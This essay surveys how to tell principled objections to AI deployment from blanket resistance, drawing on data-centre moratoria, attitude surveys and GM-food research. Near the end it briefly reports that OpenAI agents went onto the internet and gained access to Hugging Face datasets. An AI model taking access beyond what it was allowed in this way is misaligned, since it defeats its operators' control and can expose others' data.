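# Principled objections and blanket resistance to AI deployment

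## What a deployment objection is and what makes one principled

A deployment objection is an objection to using an AI system for a particular purpose, in a particular setting, under particular terms. A teacher who does not want software to mark essays has one, and so does a town that does not want its police to run face recognition on street cameras. Neither needs an opinion about how a company built the underlying model. Officials, companies and researchers who receive such objections often divide them into principled objections, which they think they ought to answer, and blanket resistance, which is opposition to AI as such and does not vary with the use or the evidence about it. If they misclassify an objection that contains something true about the system, the people responsible for that system may not find out until much later.

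By late 2026, most of the conflict over AI deployment in the United States concerned data centres, the warehouses of servers on which AI models run. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause their construction, according to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*. Voters had decided 47 ballot measures on data centres by 13 November, and *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) counted 46 results that limited development. In an October poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and about two-thirds opposed new data centres, yet 50% said AI was good for them personally. At least about 7% must therefore have called AI bad for society but good for them personally, and a simple count of people "against AI"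 would misdescribe them.

Two research communities study what can go wrong with AI. The AI safety community works on alignment, loss of control and catastrophic risks, including human extinction. A large part of this work is alignment research, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. An alignment researcher might look for ways to train a model to follow the intent of an instruction, not just its literal wording, or test whether its behaviour changes when no monitor is running. The AI ethics community works on fairness, accountability, labour and harm from systems already in use. An AI ethics researcher might ask whether a hiring tool ranks women lower and who is responsible if it does. Many people work in both communities. Still, deployment objections tend to be about bills, jobs, surveillance and who gets to decide, which are closer to the usual concerns of AI ethics.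 Alignment researchers may therefore have a reason to overlook them. The larger question behind the sorting is whether they overlook these objections more than the objections' track record warrants.

### The parts of an objection

An objection has a target, a reason, a condition that would change the objector's mind, and a demand, though objectors often leave some of these out. New York's pause on data-centre permits has all four. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it as Executive Order No. 62 on 14 July 2026, making it the first statewide pause in the country. The law firm Davis Polk's client note *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) sets out the terms. The target is any data centre that consumes, or could consume, 50 megawatts or more. The main reason is load on the grid. Projects requesting nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect, and more than 8 gigawatts of that had joined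 the queue in 2025. The pause ends when the state's Department of Public Service submits a final environmental impact statement with its findings. Until then, the state's environmental regulator must hold applications for discretionary permits, unless it had judged them complete before the order.

An objection's target, its reasons and its conditions for ending can concern different things. US Senator Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill from March 2026, would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide, but its reasons are mostly about AI. Its findings include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The conditions for ending the halt cover both AI and data centres. Congress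 would have to legislate for federal review of AI products before release, for policies against job displacement and for sharing the industry's wealth. It would also have to ensure that new data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills, take no subsidies, create union jobs and go ahead only where the affected communities approve. A reader could classify the bill as a land-use objection or as opposition to AI, depending on whether they read only the demand or only the findings. The bill presumably targets data centres because a legislature or a permit office can stop a building much more easily than it can stop a model.

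Readers can also easily mistake what an objector demands for what would satisfy them. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship in November 2026, had promised an immediate moratorium on data centres, but only until the legislature could "put in place real protections" (Hawking, 2026, *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*). The moratorium was her demand, and the protections were her condition for ending it. Press coverage often reports the demand without the condition. For example, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a 5–0 council vote in Edmond, Oklahoma, to extend a pause until 30 June 2027 while officials study possible regulations.

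### Two meanings of "principled"

People use the word "principled" for two different qualities. Sometimes they mean consistency. On this reading a principled objection is one whose holder names the target, gives a reason that they also apply to like cases, and says what should be done. At other times they mean firmness: the objector will not bend, whatever the consequences. Survey researchers tend to use the word for firmness. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, describe principled opposition to autonomous weapons as the categorical view that "machines should never make life-and-death decisions", however useful the weapons might be. They set it apart from opposition that depends on expected outcomes. (Psychologists who study moral conviction look for the same firmness when they ask whether a person would still oppose something that proved safe and beneficial.)

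An objection can be categorical, meaning that no outcome would remove it, and still be principled. Suppose someone holds that no machine should decide to kill a person, because killing calls for a human who can weigh the act and answer for it afterwards. This objection is consistent, since the reason applies to drones in the objector's own army as much as to the enemy's. It also leads to a clear demand, that a human authorise each strike. The objector would not change their mind if drones proved to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, because the objection is not about mistakes.

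An objection can be flexible without being principled. A resident might promise to accept a data centre if electricity bills stayed flat, yet have said nothing when a steelworks that used as much power opened nearby. The resident's objection is conditional, but the stated reason looks like a pretext.

A categorical objection differs from blanket resistance in that its verdict depends on how AI is used. Jungherr and colleagues have some evidence on this distinction from a January 2026 Ipsos survey, which asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from decision support without lethal force to fully autonomous killing. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle were less supportive of that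 use, but the researchers found no broad link between this conviction and support for military AI overall. The link for lethal autonomy is nearly guaranteed, since the attitude question and the scenario describe almost the same thing. The weaker link for other uses is more informative, because it suggests that most people who hold this categorical view apply it only to lethal autonomy. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, respondents who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive of its military use, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that worry about AI turns into opposition to all its uses.

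### Four examples on a grid

An objection can concern one use of AI or AI as such. It can also be conditional, meaning that its holder would withdraw it if stated conditions held, or categorical. Together, these distinctions give four kinds of objection. New York's pause and the view about lethal machines each concern one use. Two well-known candidates for objections to AI as such are the Statement on Superintelligence and "Fuck AI", a slogan that turns up on walls and windows. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, launched the Statement as a one-sentence petition in October 2025.

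| | Conditional | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| **One use** | New York's pause on permits for large data centres | Machines should never take life-and-death decisions unsupervised |
| **AI as such** | The Statement on Superintelligence | "Fuck AI" |

None of the four fits perfectly, and the misfits are instructive.

New York's order covers facilities for data storage, cloud computing and content delivery, so it is not strictly about a use of AI. A large enough video-streaming facility would count. The pause ends when the department files its study, whatever the study concludes, so the order requires the state to study the harm but doesn't require anyone to reduce it. Hochul has spoken of a pause of about one year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order contains no fixed deadline. Other objectors in the state want tighter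 limits. The legislature had passed its own one-year pause in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, and in early December lawmakers were pressing Hochul to sign stricter legislation, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

Much of the wider opposition to data centres seems to be conditional. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports an October 2026 poll which found that support for statewide moratoria softens when AI companies commit to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental harm. This is decent evidence that many objectors mean what they say about bills and water. But the poll measures their response to a promise, and a town that has heard such promises before may respond differently. Some measures have no condition. Voters in Mandan, North Dakota,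 are due to decide on 15 December whether to prohibit data centres that would draw 25 megawatts or more, and McCauley's description gives no end date. A pause with a fixed length, like the 180 days on the ballot in Hollis, Maine, expires regardless of the evidence.

The objection to machines making lethal decisions rules out an outcome absolutely, but whether it applies depends on the terms of deployment. The survey states it both as a flat "never" and as opposition to machines making such decisions without human control. Under the second wording, the objection no longer applies once a human has real control. The argument is then about what counts as real control, since a person who approves a target every few seconds is supervising in name only.

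The Statement on Superintelligence asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, gives the full text and defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The target is therefore much narrower than AI as a whole. The preamble, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as something companies pursue alongside useful tools, and several signatories praise those tools warmly. The statement is also about development, so it is related to deployment objections but not quite one itself. It is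 included in the cell because it targets a general level of ability rather than one application, and because people who oppose all AI, but only until certain conditions hold, are hard to find. The Sanders bill comes close to that position in its reasons, though not in its target.

The petition's wording leaves another gap. "Not lifted before" sets two necessary conditions for lifting the prohibition, but does not commit anyone to lifting it once both hold. This allows the signatories quoted in the press release to take different positions, perhaps without noticing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the petition as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", merely a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that humans could neither understand nor control. If so, no scientific consensus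 that it is controllable could ever be correct, and Fry's objection is in effect categorical. The institute's own poll does not distinguish between these positions. It found 64% agreement that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, but an option that includes this condition also attracts people who would object even if it were met.

The slogan has the opposite problem because it has almost no content to check. Sasha Luccioni photographed "FUCK AI" on the window of a Montréal building, next to an anarchist symbol and the words "SOCIAL WAR ON THE SMART CITY". In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), she and the philosopher Travis LaCroix argue that the target of such protest is indeterminate because "AI" has no single referent. The word can mean a statistical method, a chatbot, a data centre or a science-fiction machine, and speakers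 switch between these meanings without saying so. Protesters' posters variously show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures on the water that chatbots use. Vandals in Montréal left a call to burn data centres on the walls of Mila, a research institute.

Luccioni and LaCroix go further and liken much of the talk about AI to a moral panic, in which outrage at a convenient scapegoat exceeds the actual harm. Their argument about the word is convincing. Their diagnosis of panic is weaker for individual protesters, because they analysed language without asking them what they meant. They also accept that the anxieties are often justified, and they describe data-centre moratoria, strikes and copyright lawsuits as reactions to material conditions. The neighbouring words on that Montréal window suggest a fairly specific grievance about urban surveillance, so the person who wrote the graffiti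 might not belong in the bottom-right cell, even though the two words themselves do.

### Three questions to ask of an objection

A useful test of an objection is whether its verdict varies from case to case. New York's order passes easily because it leaves out smaller facilities and those used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Someone who gives the same answer about cancer screening, lethal drones and spam filters, whatever the evidence, is engaged in blanket resistance. Most objectors discuss only the system in front of them, which isn't evidence of their views on others, so it is only fair to ask about other cases before calling their objection blanket resistance.

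The reason for a principled objection should also apply to the objector's own side, and New York does less well on this test. A research data centre that draws 50 megawatts loads the grid exactly as much as a commercial one, but Davis Polk lists Empire AI's facilities among those exempt. Empire AI is a university computing consortium that the state helps to fund. There may be a respectable explanation, such as a judgement that public research is worth the strain. But then load is not the only reason, and Hochul should tell the public what else justifies the exemption.

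The last question is what would satisfy the objector. A categorical objector can honestly answer "nothing would, for this use" and still say what should happen instead. A condition nobody could meet deserves suspicion. The Sanders bill requires assurance that no new AI data centre will "harm the environment", a standard that, read strictly, no large building could meet. It is unclear from the text whether the bill's sponsors would accept a looser reading. A condition can also be so vague that the objector can later change what counts as meeting it, which is a risk with "strong public buy-in".

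These questions test the form of an objection, so they favour people with lawyers and time. A nurse who says only that the new system "feels wrong" may have noticed something that a well-drafted petition misses. The questions also can't show whether an objector is sincere. In September 2026, Governor Greg Abbott announced a pause on data-centre approvals in Texas, saying that "Texans must come first". Hinojosa's campaign called the pause a scam that he would probably drop after the election, and the state lifted it in November, after Abbott lost. A reader could not have judged from his stated reason alone whether to believe him or the campaign.

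Above all, answering the questions does not establish whether an objection is correct. A person can consistently apply a false belief about electricity prices, and a person who opposes every AI system will sometimes be right about one of them. How much anyone should learn from such a critic depends on how often they also object to systems that turn out harmless. In New York, whether large data centres will overload the grid depends on generation, transmission and how many of the queued projects get built. An engineer would have to work that out even if every objector in the state had failed all three questions.

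## The view that most opposition to AI is a blanket moral stance

Several psychologists who study attitudes to AI believe that most opponents object to AI as a whole rather than to a particular use of it. They think that an opponent first feels that AI is wrong and then finds practical reasons. Suppose a colleague refuses to use a chatbot because data centres consume too much water. When told that a single query uses very little, the colleague complains that chatbots make mistakes, and when told that newer ones make fewer, the colleague says that people ought to do their own work. The colleague still refuses after both practical reasons have been answered, which suggests that the refusal never depended on them.

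If most opponents are like this, developers and officials can learn very little about a system from the objections to it, because the same people would have objected to a harmless one. But the colleague might have had three reasons from the start, each sufficient on its own. Someone who won't buy a house because it is damp, noisy and overpriced still won't buy it when the price falls. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how people's views on different uses of AI are related and what, if anything, would change those views.

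### The moralization study

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for the view. Early versions of the preprint contained two studies, and later ones contain four. To moralize something is to treat it as a matter of right and wrong rather than just taste or convenience. According to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, people with a moral conviction tend to regard it as an objective fact that holds for everyone, and they resist weighing it against costs and benefits.

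The researchers first examined moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. They found AI about as moralized as vaccines and genetically modified (GM) food, two technologies whose moral opponents psychologists have studied for decades. A co-author's summary, reposted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the number of headlines as 69,890 and ranks AI above both. It dates the sharpest rise to the weeks after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The headlines are decent evidence that Americans were reading about AI in moral terms, but they are weak evidence about why any of them opposed it, because editors write headlines and moral language can praise as well as condemn.

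More direct evidence comes from surveys of representative samples of Americans, in which between 6% and 44% of respondents opposed the use of AI, depending on the application. The researchers describe this as "few", which understates the upper figure. Most opponents showed consequence insensitivity, meaning they would still oppose the application if it proved safe and beneficial, by their own account. They also tended to say that it was equally wrong in any amount, and wrong everywhere, whatever the local opinion. Yet these moralizers typically explained their opposition in practical terms. The researchers take this as a sign that the moral reaction comes first and people add the practical argument later.

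The claim about consequences was narrower in an early two-study version of the preprint, where most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI, but not for the fourth application, presumably chatbots. So even people's willingness to ignore consequences seems to depend somewhat on the use. In another two-study version, the researchers reported that most participants did not oppose using AI.

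The last of the four studies tested whether these attitudes affect behaviour. The researchers invited people from two of the surveys back 75 and 573 days later and gave them a task on which they could use AI. In another four-study version, they describe it as a grading task, and using AI would have benefited the participants. A person whose earlier moralization score was one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. (In a bell-shaped distribution, one standard deviation is the gap between an average person and someone who scores higher than about 84% of people.)

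This is the preprint's best evidence that opponents' attitudes were fairly stable, since they still predicted behaviour 573 days later. But the result doesn't show that the moral feeling came before the reasons. Someone who had come to disapprove of AI because they thought it did shoddy work would also still avoid it. The result also counts against the suspicion that opponents are insincere. We usually take a vegetarian who declines a free steak to be acting on principle, and these participants gave up a benefit in much the same way.

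Disapproval of AI can extend to the people who use it. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports four studies, with 1,219 participants in three countries, in which people judged someone who completed a task with AI to have a lower moral character than someone who did it without. The paper attributes this to how much effort each person seemed to have made. This moral reaction is quite specific to people who seem to have avoided work, so it would presumably not apply to a hospital that uses AI to schedule its operating theatres.

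### One attitude behind many answers

The case for a blanket stance depends heavily on a statistical result. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that a single latent factor best explained attitudes to the different applications. A latent factor is something that nobody measures directly but that would explain why people's answers to several questions go together. Pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry, for instance, and a statistician might explain this by supposing that each pupil has some general mathematical ability. For attitudes to AI, a simple version of the model is:

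opposition of person *i* to use *j* = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ × *F*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

*F*ᵢ is the person's general attitude to AI, and *b*ⱼ is how strongly opposition to this use reflects that attitude. *a*ⱼ is how much someone with an average general attitude opposes the use, and *e*ᵢⱼ covers everything else. The researchers used structural equation modelling, which tests how well a proposed set of hidden causes reproduces the correlations in the data. One general factor reproduced the correlations better than separate factors for separate domains.

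But this model allows opposition to vary enormously between uses, because *F* explains differences between people, while each use has its own *a*. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rate their opposition from 0 to 10. They answer 0, 1 and 2 for spam filters, 4, 5 and 6 for AI-generated art, and 8, 9 and 10 for software that sentences criminals. Carla is always the most opposed and Ana the least, so one factor accounts for every difference between them. Yet none of them is a blanket resister, since all three accept spam filters and strongly oppose automated sentencing.

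The survey figures limit how common blanket resistance can be. Anyone who opposed every application also opposed the least unpopular one, so at most 6% of respondents in the survey that produced the 6% figure opposed everything on the list. If the 44% figure came from the same survey, at most about one in seven opponents of the most unpopular application opposed all of them, and the rest did not oppose at least one.

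The single factor still means that a person who opposes AI art is more likely than others to oppose legal AI, and that some general attitude probably contributes to both objections. This attitude may not be a moral intuition. Someone who distrusts the companies behind AI, or thinks nobody is held accountable for its mistakes, has the same reason to dislike many applications and will give correlated answers. People usually expect this kind of consistency from principled objectors.

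The applications may also have been too similar to reveal separate concerns. The summary on Marginal Revolution lists art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. In most of these, software does something that people value partly because another person does it. If a survey also covered weather forecasting and breast-cancer screening, explaining the responses might well require a second factor.

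The summary's author concludes that when someone's reasons against AI fail one after another, "you're probably not watching someone think". This goes well beyond the evidence, which consists of correlations between answers. To show that reasons play no part, the researchers would have to change people's beliefs about AI's effects and find that their opposition stayed the same.

### The precedent of GM food

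The survey questions have a precedent in research on GM food, and Yoel Inbar worked on both projects. In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) asked Americans whether they agreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals: "I do not oppose this"; it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks"; allowing a little is as wrong as allowing twice as much; and it would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought otherwise.

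The researchers called people absolutists if they opposed genetic engineering and agreed with the statement about prohibition. Of the 803 people who gave usable answers, 64% were opponents, and 71% of the opponents were absolutists. That makes absolutists 46% of the sample, more than the share who opposed any application of AI in the later surveys.

GM food is a favourable case for the view. Scientific bodies broadly agreed that eating GM crops is no riskier than eating conventional ones, yet only 37% of the American public thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 88% of members of the country's largest scientific association. Opponents had also resisted golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A to people in poor countries. Many Americans held firm opinions while knowing little about the subject. In a 2013 survey, 54% said they knew very little or nothing about biotechnology.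 Scott and colleagues argued that this combination makes more sense if people are applying a moral rule than weighing risks and benefits. They also found that absolutists were more disgusted than other opponents by stories about people eating GM food.

No comparable scientific consensus exists for AI as a whole. Some of the field's most respected researchers warn that it could cause a catastrophe, and one can infer little about the safety of one application from the safety of another. A person who dismisses assurances that AI is safe may be stubborn, but is not ignoring settled science.

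More fundamentally, respondents may not accept the premise of the question about consequences. *No Absolutism Here* (Gray and Schein, 2016) points out that people who agreed with the statement about prohibition also saw GM food as risky and lacking in benefits. To answer, they had to imagine that they were wrong about both and predict what they would then think. Gray and Schein compare this to child prostitution, which most people would say should be illegal however great its benefits. Most would struggle even to imagine what the benefits could be, yet they condemn it because it harms children. Agreeing with a "no matter what" statement therefore does not prove that harm plays no part in someone's judgement.

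Gray and Schein then reanalysed the original data and found that perceived risk was the best predictor of absolutists' support for restrictions on GM food, with a coefficient of 0.56. Among people who were not absolutists, it was 0.41. If absolutists ignored consequences, the risk they saw in GM food should have had little to do with how strictly they wanted to regulate it. Once the model included risk and anger, the coefficient for disgust among absolutists was only 0.08, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

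The reanalysis seriously weakens, but does not refute, the claim that absolutists are indifferent to harm. People may see GM food as risky because they already dislike it, as Scott and colleagues had noted in their paper, and this would produce the same correlation. The original researchers published a reply rejecting the reanalysis, and survey data of this kind can't show whether the dislike or the perceived risk came first. The premise that a technology has been proved safe is probably even harder to accept for AI. A respondent who hears that an AI companion has "proved safe" might reasonably wonder who tested it, for how long, and whether the company paid for the testing.

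*Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of American and Canadian views on gene editing in agriculture, draws on research into "taboo trade-offs", choices that people find so repugnant that they reject the question itself. Someone who ticks "prohibit it no matter what" may be protesting against being asked to make such a trade-off, in which case their answer would be a poor guide to what they would do if offered real benefits.

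Scott and colleagues' measure looks less alarming beside their comparison case, which applied the same statements to fishing methods that kill dolphins. Absolute opponents made up about 72% of respondents with usable answers and 77% of those who opposed the practice. By this measure, opposition to killing dolphins was slightly more absolute than opposition to GM food. Few people would conclude that opponents of dolphin deaths have nothing to say about fishing, or that a fishing company could safely ignore them.

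The measure barely distinguishes between opponents in Europe. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin surveyed 1,599 people in France, Germany and the United States. They classified 93.1% of French opponents and 87.4% of German opponents as consequence-insensitive. It seems more likely that many people who dislike something will agree with a strongly worded statement against it than that nearly every French opponent has an unshakeable moral conviction about crops.

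Even real moral convictions can respond to argument. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, a 2019 conference talk by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, reported that opposition to genetically engineered food responded specifically to counter-arguments about morality. If the same holds for AI, a company that answers a moral objection with accuracy figures hasn't addressed the objection, and shouldn't conclude from its failure that the objector can't be persuaded.

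### The reversal test

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a different way to check whether an objection is more than a reflex. It is meant to detect status quo bias, a preference for the way things are merely because they are that way. Their leading example was a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. If someone thinks that changing some quantity would be bad overall, the test is to ask them about a change in the opposite direction. If they think that would be bad too, they are in effect claiming that the current level is about the best available. Most quantities could take many values, and few of those values are best. It would be a coincidence if the world had happened to settle on one, so the person owes an explanation of why it did.

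Suppose a hospital uses software to read 30% of its mammograms without a radiologist. The management wants to raise this to 60%, and the radiologists object that more cancers would be missed. To apply the reversal test, the management asks whether the hospital should cut the share to 10%. If the radiologists say no because waiting times would grow, they have to explain why 30% is about right. They might have an excellent answer. For example, the hospital may have checked the software's accuracy only on simple scans, which make up 30% of the total. Retraining staff and changing procedures also takes time and money, which can justify keeping the current share. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet this challenge, in a passage that appears in LessWrong's entry *Reversal test*. But if the radiologists can say only that the present arrangement works, the management has some reason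 to suspect status quo bias.

Suppose the radiologists reply that 10% would be better than 30%, and zero better still. They pass the reversal test because they want less automation from any starting point, which shows no attachment to the status quo. A blanket resister would give the same answer. The test can therefore identify people who defend whatever level of AI they happen to have, but not the blanket resisters this view is about.

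The test also suits only some decisions because, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *The reversal test* explains, it applies to changes along a continuous dimension. A town without face recognition cannot have less of it, so residents who oppose the first camera have no opposite change to consider. Many disputes over AI concern such first deployments. The test is more useful when an institution wants to expand a system it already has.

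### "AI" as a scapegoat

Luccioni and LaCroix, who are critics of the industry, similarly conclude that opposing "AI" wholesale is misdirected, because the term does not refer to a single thing. They add that there are no agreed criteria for what counts as AI, and that the things people call AI may not share a nature that makes them one kind of technology. A criticism of one system may therefore not hold for another.

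Praise of AI is vague in the same way, and that vagueness helps the companies. Luccioni and LaCroix quote a 2026 interview in which Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, predicted much greater use of fossil fuels over the next few years but advised anyone who wants a sustainable future to "lean into AI". They reply that the models most useful for climate work are mostly small and predictive, whereas large language models are driving the construction of data centres. A protester who attacks AI as one thing accepts the premise that lets Huang defend chatbots by pointing to climate models.

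Luccioni and LaCroix base their argument about moral panic on the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of how panics develop. The press exaggerates a fairly minor incident, and public figures condemn those involved, usually a marginal group, as a threat to society's values. Experts then offer diagnoses, and governments introduce controls that often outlast the fear. Luccioni and LaCroix think AI reverses this pattern, because company heads and investors raise the alarm and the supposed menace is their own product. Warning that a product could end civilisation implies that it is extremely powerful, which helps attract investment. The warning also distracts from concerns about energy, water, labour and copyright, and may lead to licensing rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. On this account, protesters who repeat the warnings unwittingly help to market the product.

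People who take catastrophic risk seriously can reply that a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. To call the fear a panic, Luccioni and LaCroix need to show that it far exceeds the harm. Because the catastrophe has not happened, they must argue that it is unlikely, but they spend much more effort on who benefits from the fear than on whether it is justified. They acknowledge in their introduction that some of the field's "most revered researchers" have issued such warnings, and many of those researchers have no AI product to sell. Marketing is also a poor explanation for the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want to prohibit the product that the leading companies are trying to build.

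Luccioni and LaCroix's discussion of one incident shows how the two sides can end up arguing about different questions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had developed went onto the internet and gained access to datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix object that calling the agents "rogue" presented a corporate security failure as a mysterious quirk of behaviour. They are right that OpenAI should answer for it under ordinary law. But a safety researcher can agree and still want to know why the agents did it, since a more capable system with the same tendency could do more damage.

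The vagueness of the word "AI" is also a reason to doubt that anti-AI slogans express blanket resistance. Luccioni and LaCroix note that the public and the financial markets now largely equate "AI" with generative language models and chatbots. If so, many people who say they are against AI have a fairly definite target in mind and are using the popular name for it. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study of visual artists in which 99% disliked AI and 85% refused to use it at all, and describe this as a rejection of the technology as a whole. But they also report that artists have lost commissions to image generators and that some employers have forced artists to use them. An artist with those experiences who says "I hate AI" is probably not objecting to uses such as tumour detection.

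Wholesale opposition can also make practical sense when different systems depend on the same resource. A resident worried about the electricity supply does not need to distinguish a chatbot from a video generator if one data centre runs both. Luccioni and LaCroix's advice to name the exact technology is good advice for a legislator drafting a law on hiring software, but it matters less to someone who objects to the data centre itself.

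The philosopher Bracanović (2026) applies a similar diagnosis to professional critics. In *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, he argues that AI ethicists treat too many developments as pressing moral problems, partly because of evolved habits of mind. For our ancestors, mistaking a cheat for an honest partner usually did more harm than the opposite mistake, so natural selection favoured minds prone to false alarms. He adds that the profession rewards people who discover new moral problems. His opening example is a couple whom several ethicists condemned around 1991 for conceiving a child whose bone marrow could save their dying daughter. The practice has since become fairly uncontroversial.

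Bracanović accepts that many concerns in AI ethics are legitimate, and he concedes that he has no direct data on whether ethicists are prone to one of the biases he describes, seeing minds where there are none. The medical example shows that ethicists can be wrong, but not how often. He also compares counts of web pages, finding for instance that "AI takeover" returns nearly as many results as "military takeover", but these counts measure how much people write about a subject, not how often ethicists are wrong about it. And if humans evolved to see minds where there are none, the people who build and sell chatbots share the bias, which could make them too optimistic about what their products understand.

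### How opposition varies with the use

The most direct way to test for blanket resistance is to ask the same people about many uses. In a preregistered study, *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?*, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) did this with 587 people and 100 applications. They introduce the problem with two contrasts, each within a single field. People may welcome software that helps a radiologist but strongly oppose software that decides on treatment by itself. They may like a tool that helps artists develop ideas but condemn one that copies a particular artist's style without permission. The technology could be the same within each pair, but the uses differ in who makes the decision or whether someone has consented.

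This fits badly with a general verdict on AI, but it can coexist with a general attitude. In the earlier model, the contrasts between applications belong to *a*, while the moralization researchers mostly studied *F*. A developer needs to know about both to predict whether people will accept a particular product, and averages across people are more informative about the product.

Studies of narrower groups and subjects support the same conclusion. In *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics*, future engineers' moral objections were concentrated on a few high-risk uses, including autonomous weapons, surveillance, emotional manipulation and automated decisions in justice and healthcare. Engineering students are probably less hostile to technology than most people, but the general public made similar distinctions within military AI in the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues. In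 Chalfant's October poll, opposition to data centres softened when companies promised to pay for the electricity, which should not have happened if opponents were unwilling to consider consequences.

The view is partly right. Many people who oppose a particular use of AI say no evidence would change their minds, and people's general attitudes to AI help predict who will say this. But there is little support for concluding that these opponents reject AI for every purpose. Most opponents may well rule out one or two uses entirely and be relaxed about the rest.

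A categorical reason for opposing AI is still a reason, and at least one of the moralization researchers seems to accept this. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who supervised Oldemburgo de Mello's doctorate, introduced her August essay (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026) in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*. He writes there that moralizers are a minority, and that she agrees a categorical stance on AI could be reasonable before asking whether it is. That is the right question, but a survey of attitudes can't answer it. The answer depends on what the stance is about. It would be hard to defend the view that no machine should ever process language, but many lawyers would recognise the view that no one should go to prison on the decision of something that can't be held to account.

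Suppose a court plans to use sentencing software, and most people who object would still object if the software made fewer errors than judges. The court can learn from them that a more accurate version would not satisfy them, but that a guaranteed hearing before a human judge might. It can't learn the software's error rate from them, so it should measure that separately.

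## The view that opposition is evidence about a particular use

A court can measure the error rate of its sentencing software only after someone decides which errors to look for. Defendants and their lawyers may notice an error the supplier never tested for, such as counting an old arrest as a conviction. Since the 1980s, several sociologists of technology have argued that opposition often reveals such errors. They treat an objection as information about a particular use of a technology, and they think officials who attribute it to ignorance or fear discard that information.

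Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, gave an early version of the argument in his 1986 article *Controversies as Informal Technology Assessment*. In formal technology assessment, experts study a technology's likely effects, usually for a government. Rip argued that a public controversy does part of this assessment without anyone organising it. Opponents look for harms that the promoters overlooked, promoters look for mistakes in the opponents' case, and each side has a strong motive to check the other's claims. Everyone may end up knowing more than they would have learned from the official study alone.

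*Energy justice and controversies* (Pesch, Correljé and colleagues, 2016) describes how formal and informal assessments interact in Dutch energy projects. Formal assessment follows legal procedure. When people think it has neglected something they value, they begin to assess the project themselves in public debate, which the researchers call "overflowing". Sometimes the debate then changes the formal procedure ("backflowing"). On this account, a controversy suggests that the official assessment left something out, or at least that people believe it did.

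People don't always learn from controversies. *Formal and informal assessment of energy technologies* (Pesch, Correlje and colleagues, 2017) examines a plan to store captured carbon dioxide in Barendrecht and another to drill for shale gas in Boxtel. The two sides developed their arguments in response to each other, and at times this only entrenched their positions. Once that has happened, a new objection may give officials more information about the dispute than about the project.

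### Resistance as pain

The psychologist Martin Bauer compares resistance to acute pain, which he calls "a signal that something is going wrong" in *Resistance to new technology and its effects* (1995). Pain draws attention to the trouble, makes people evaluate what they are doing and often leads them to do it differently. A runner with a sharp pain in the knee, for example, might shorten her stride or stop. Bauer thinks resistance can do the same for a technological project. His *Towards a functional analysis of resistance* (1995), from the same book, adds that the signal raises the question of whether to continue and, if so, how.

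The comparison with pain also suggests two ways opposition can mislead. Pain is a more reliable sign that something is wrong than of what is wrong, and a pain in the arm can come from the heart. Chronic pain can also continue long after an injury has healed, much as a blanket resister keeps objecting whatever the engineers fix.

Bauer reserves the word "resistance" for actions that the people behind a project did not expect, and calls challenges through the usual channels "opposition". This distinction helps explain why some objections are more informative than others. A hospital manager learns nothing from another complaint by a doctor known to complain about every new computer system, but does learn something if a ward that has welcomed every previous system refuses to use this one, and should probably investigate.

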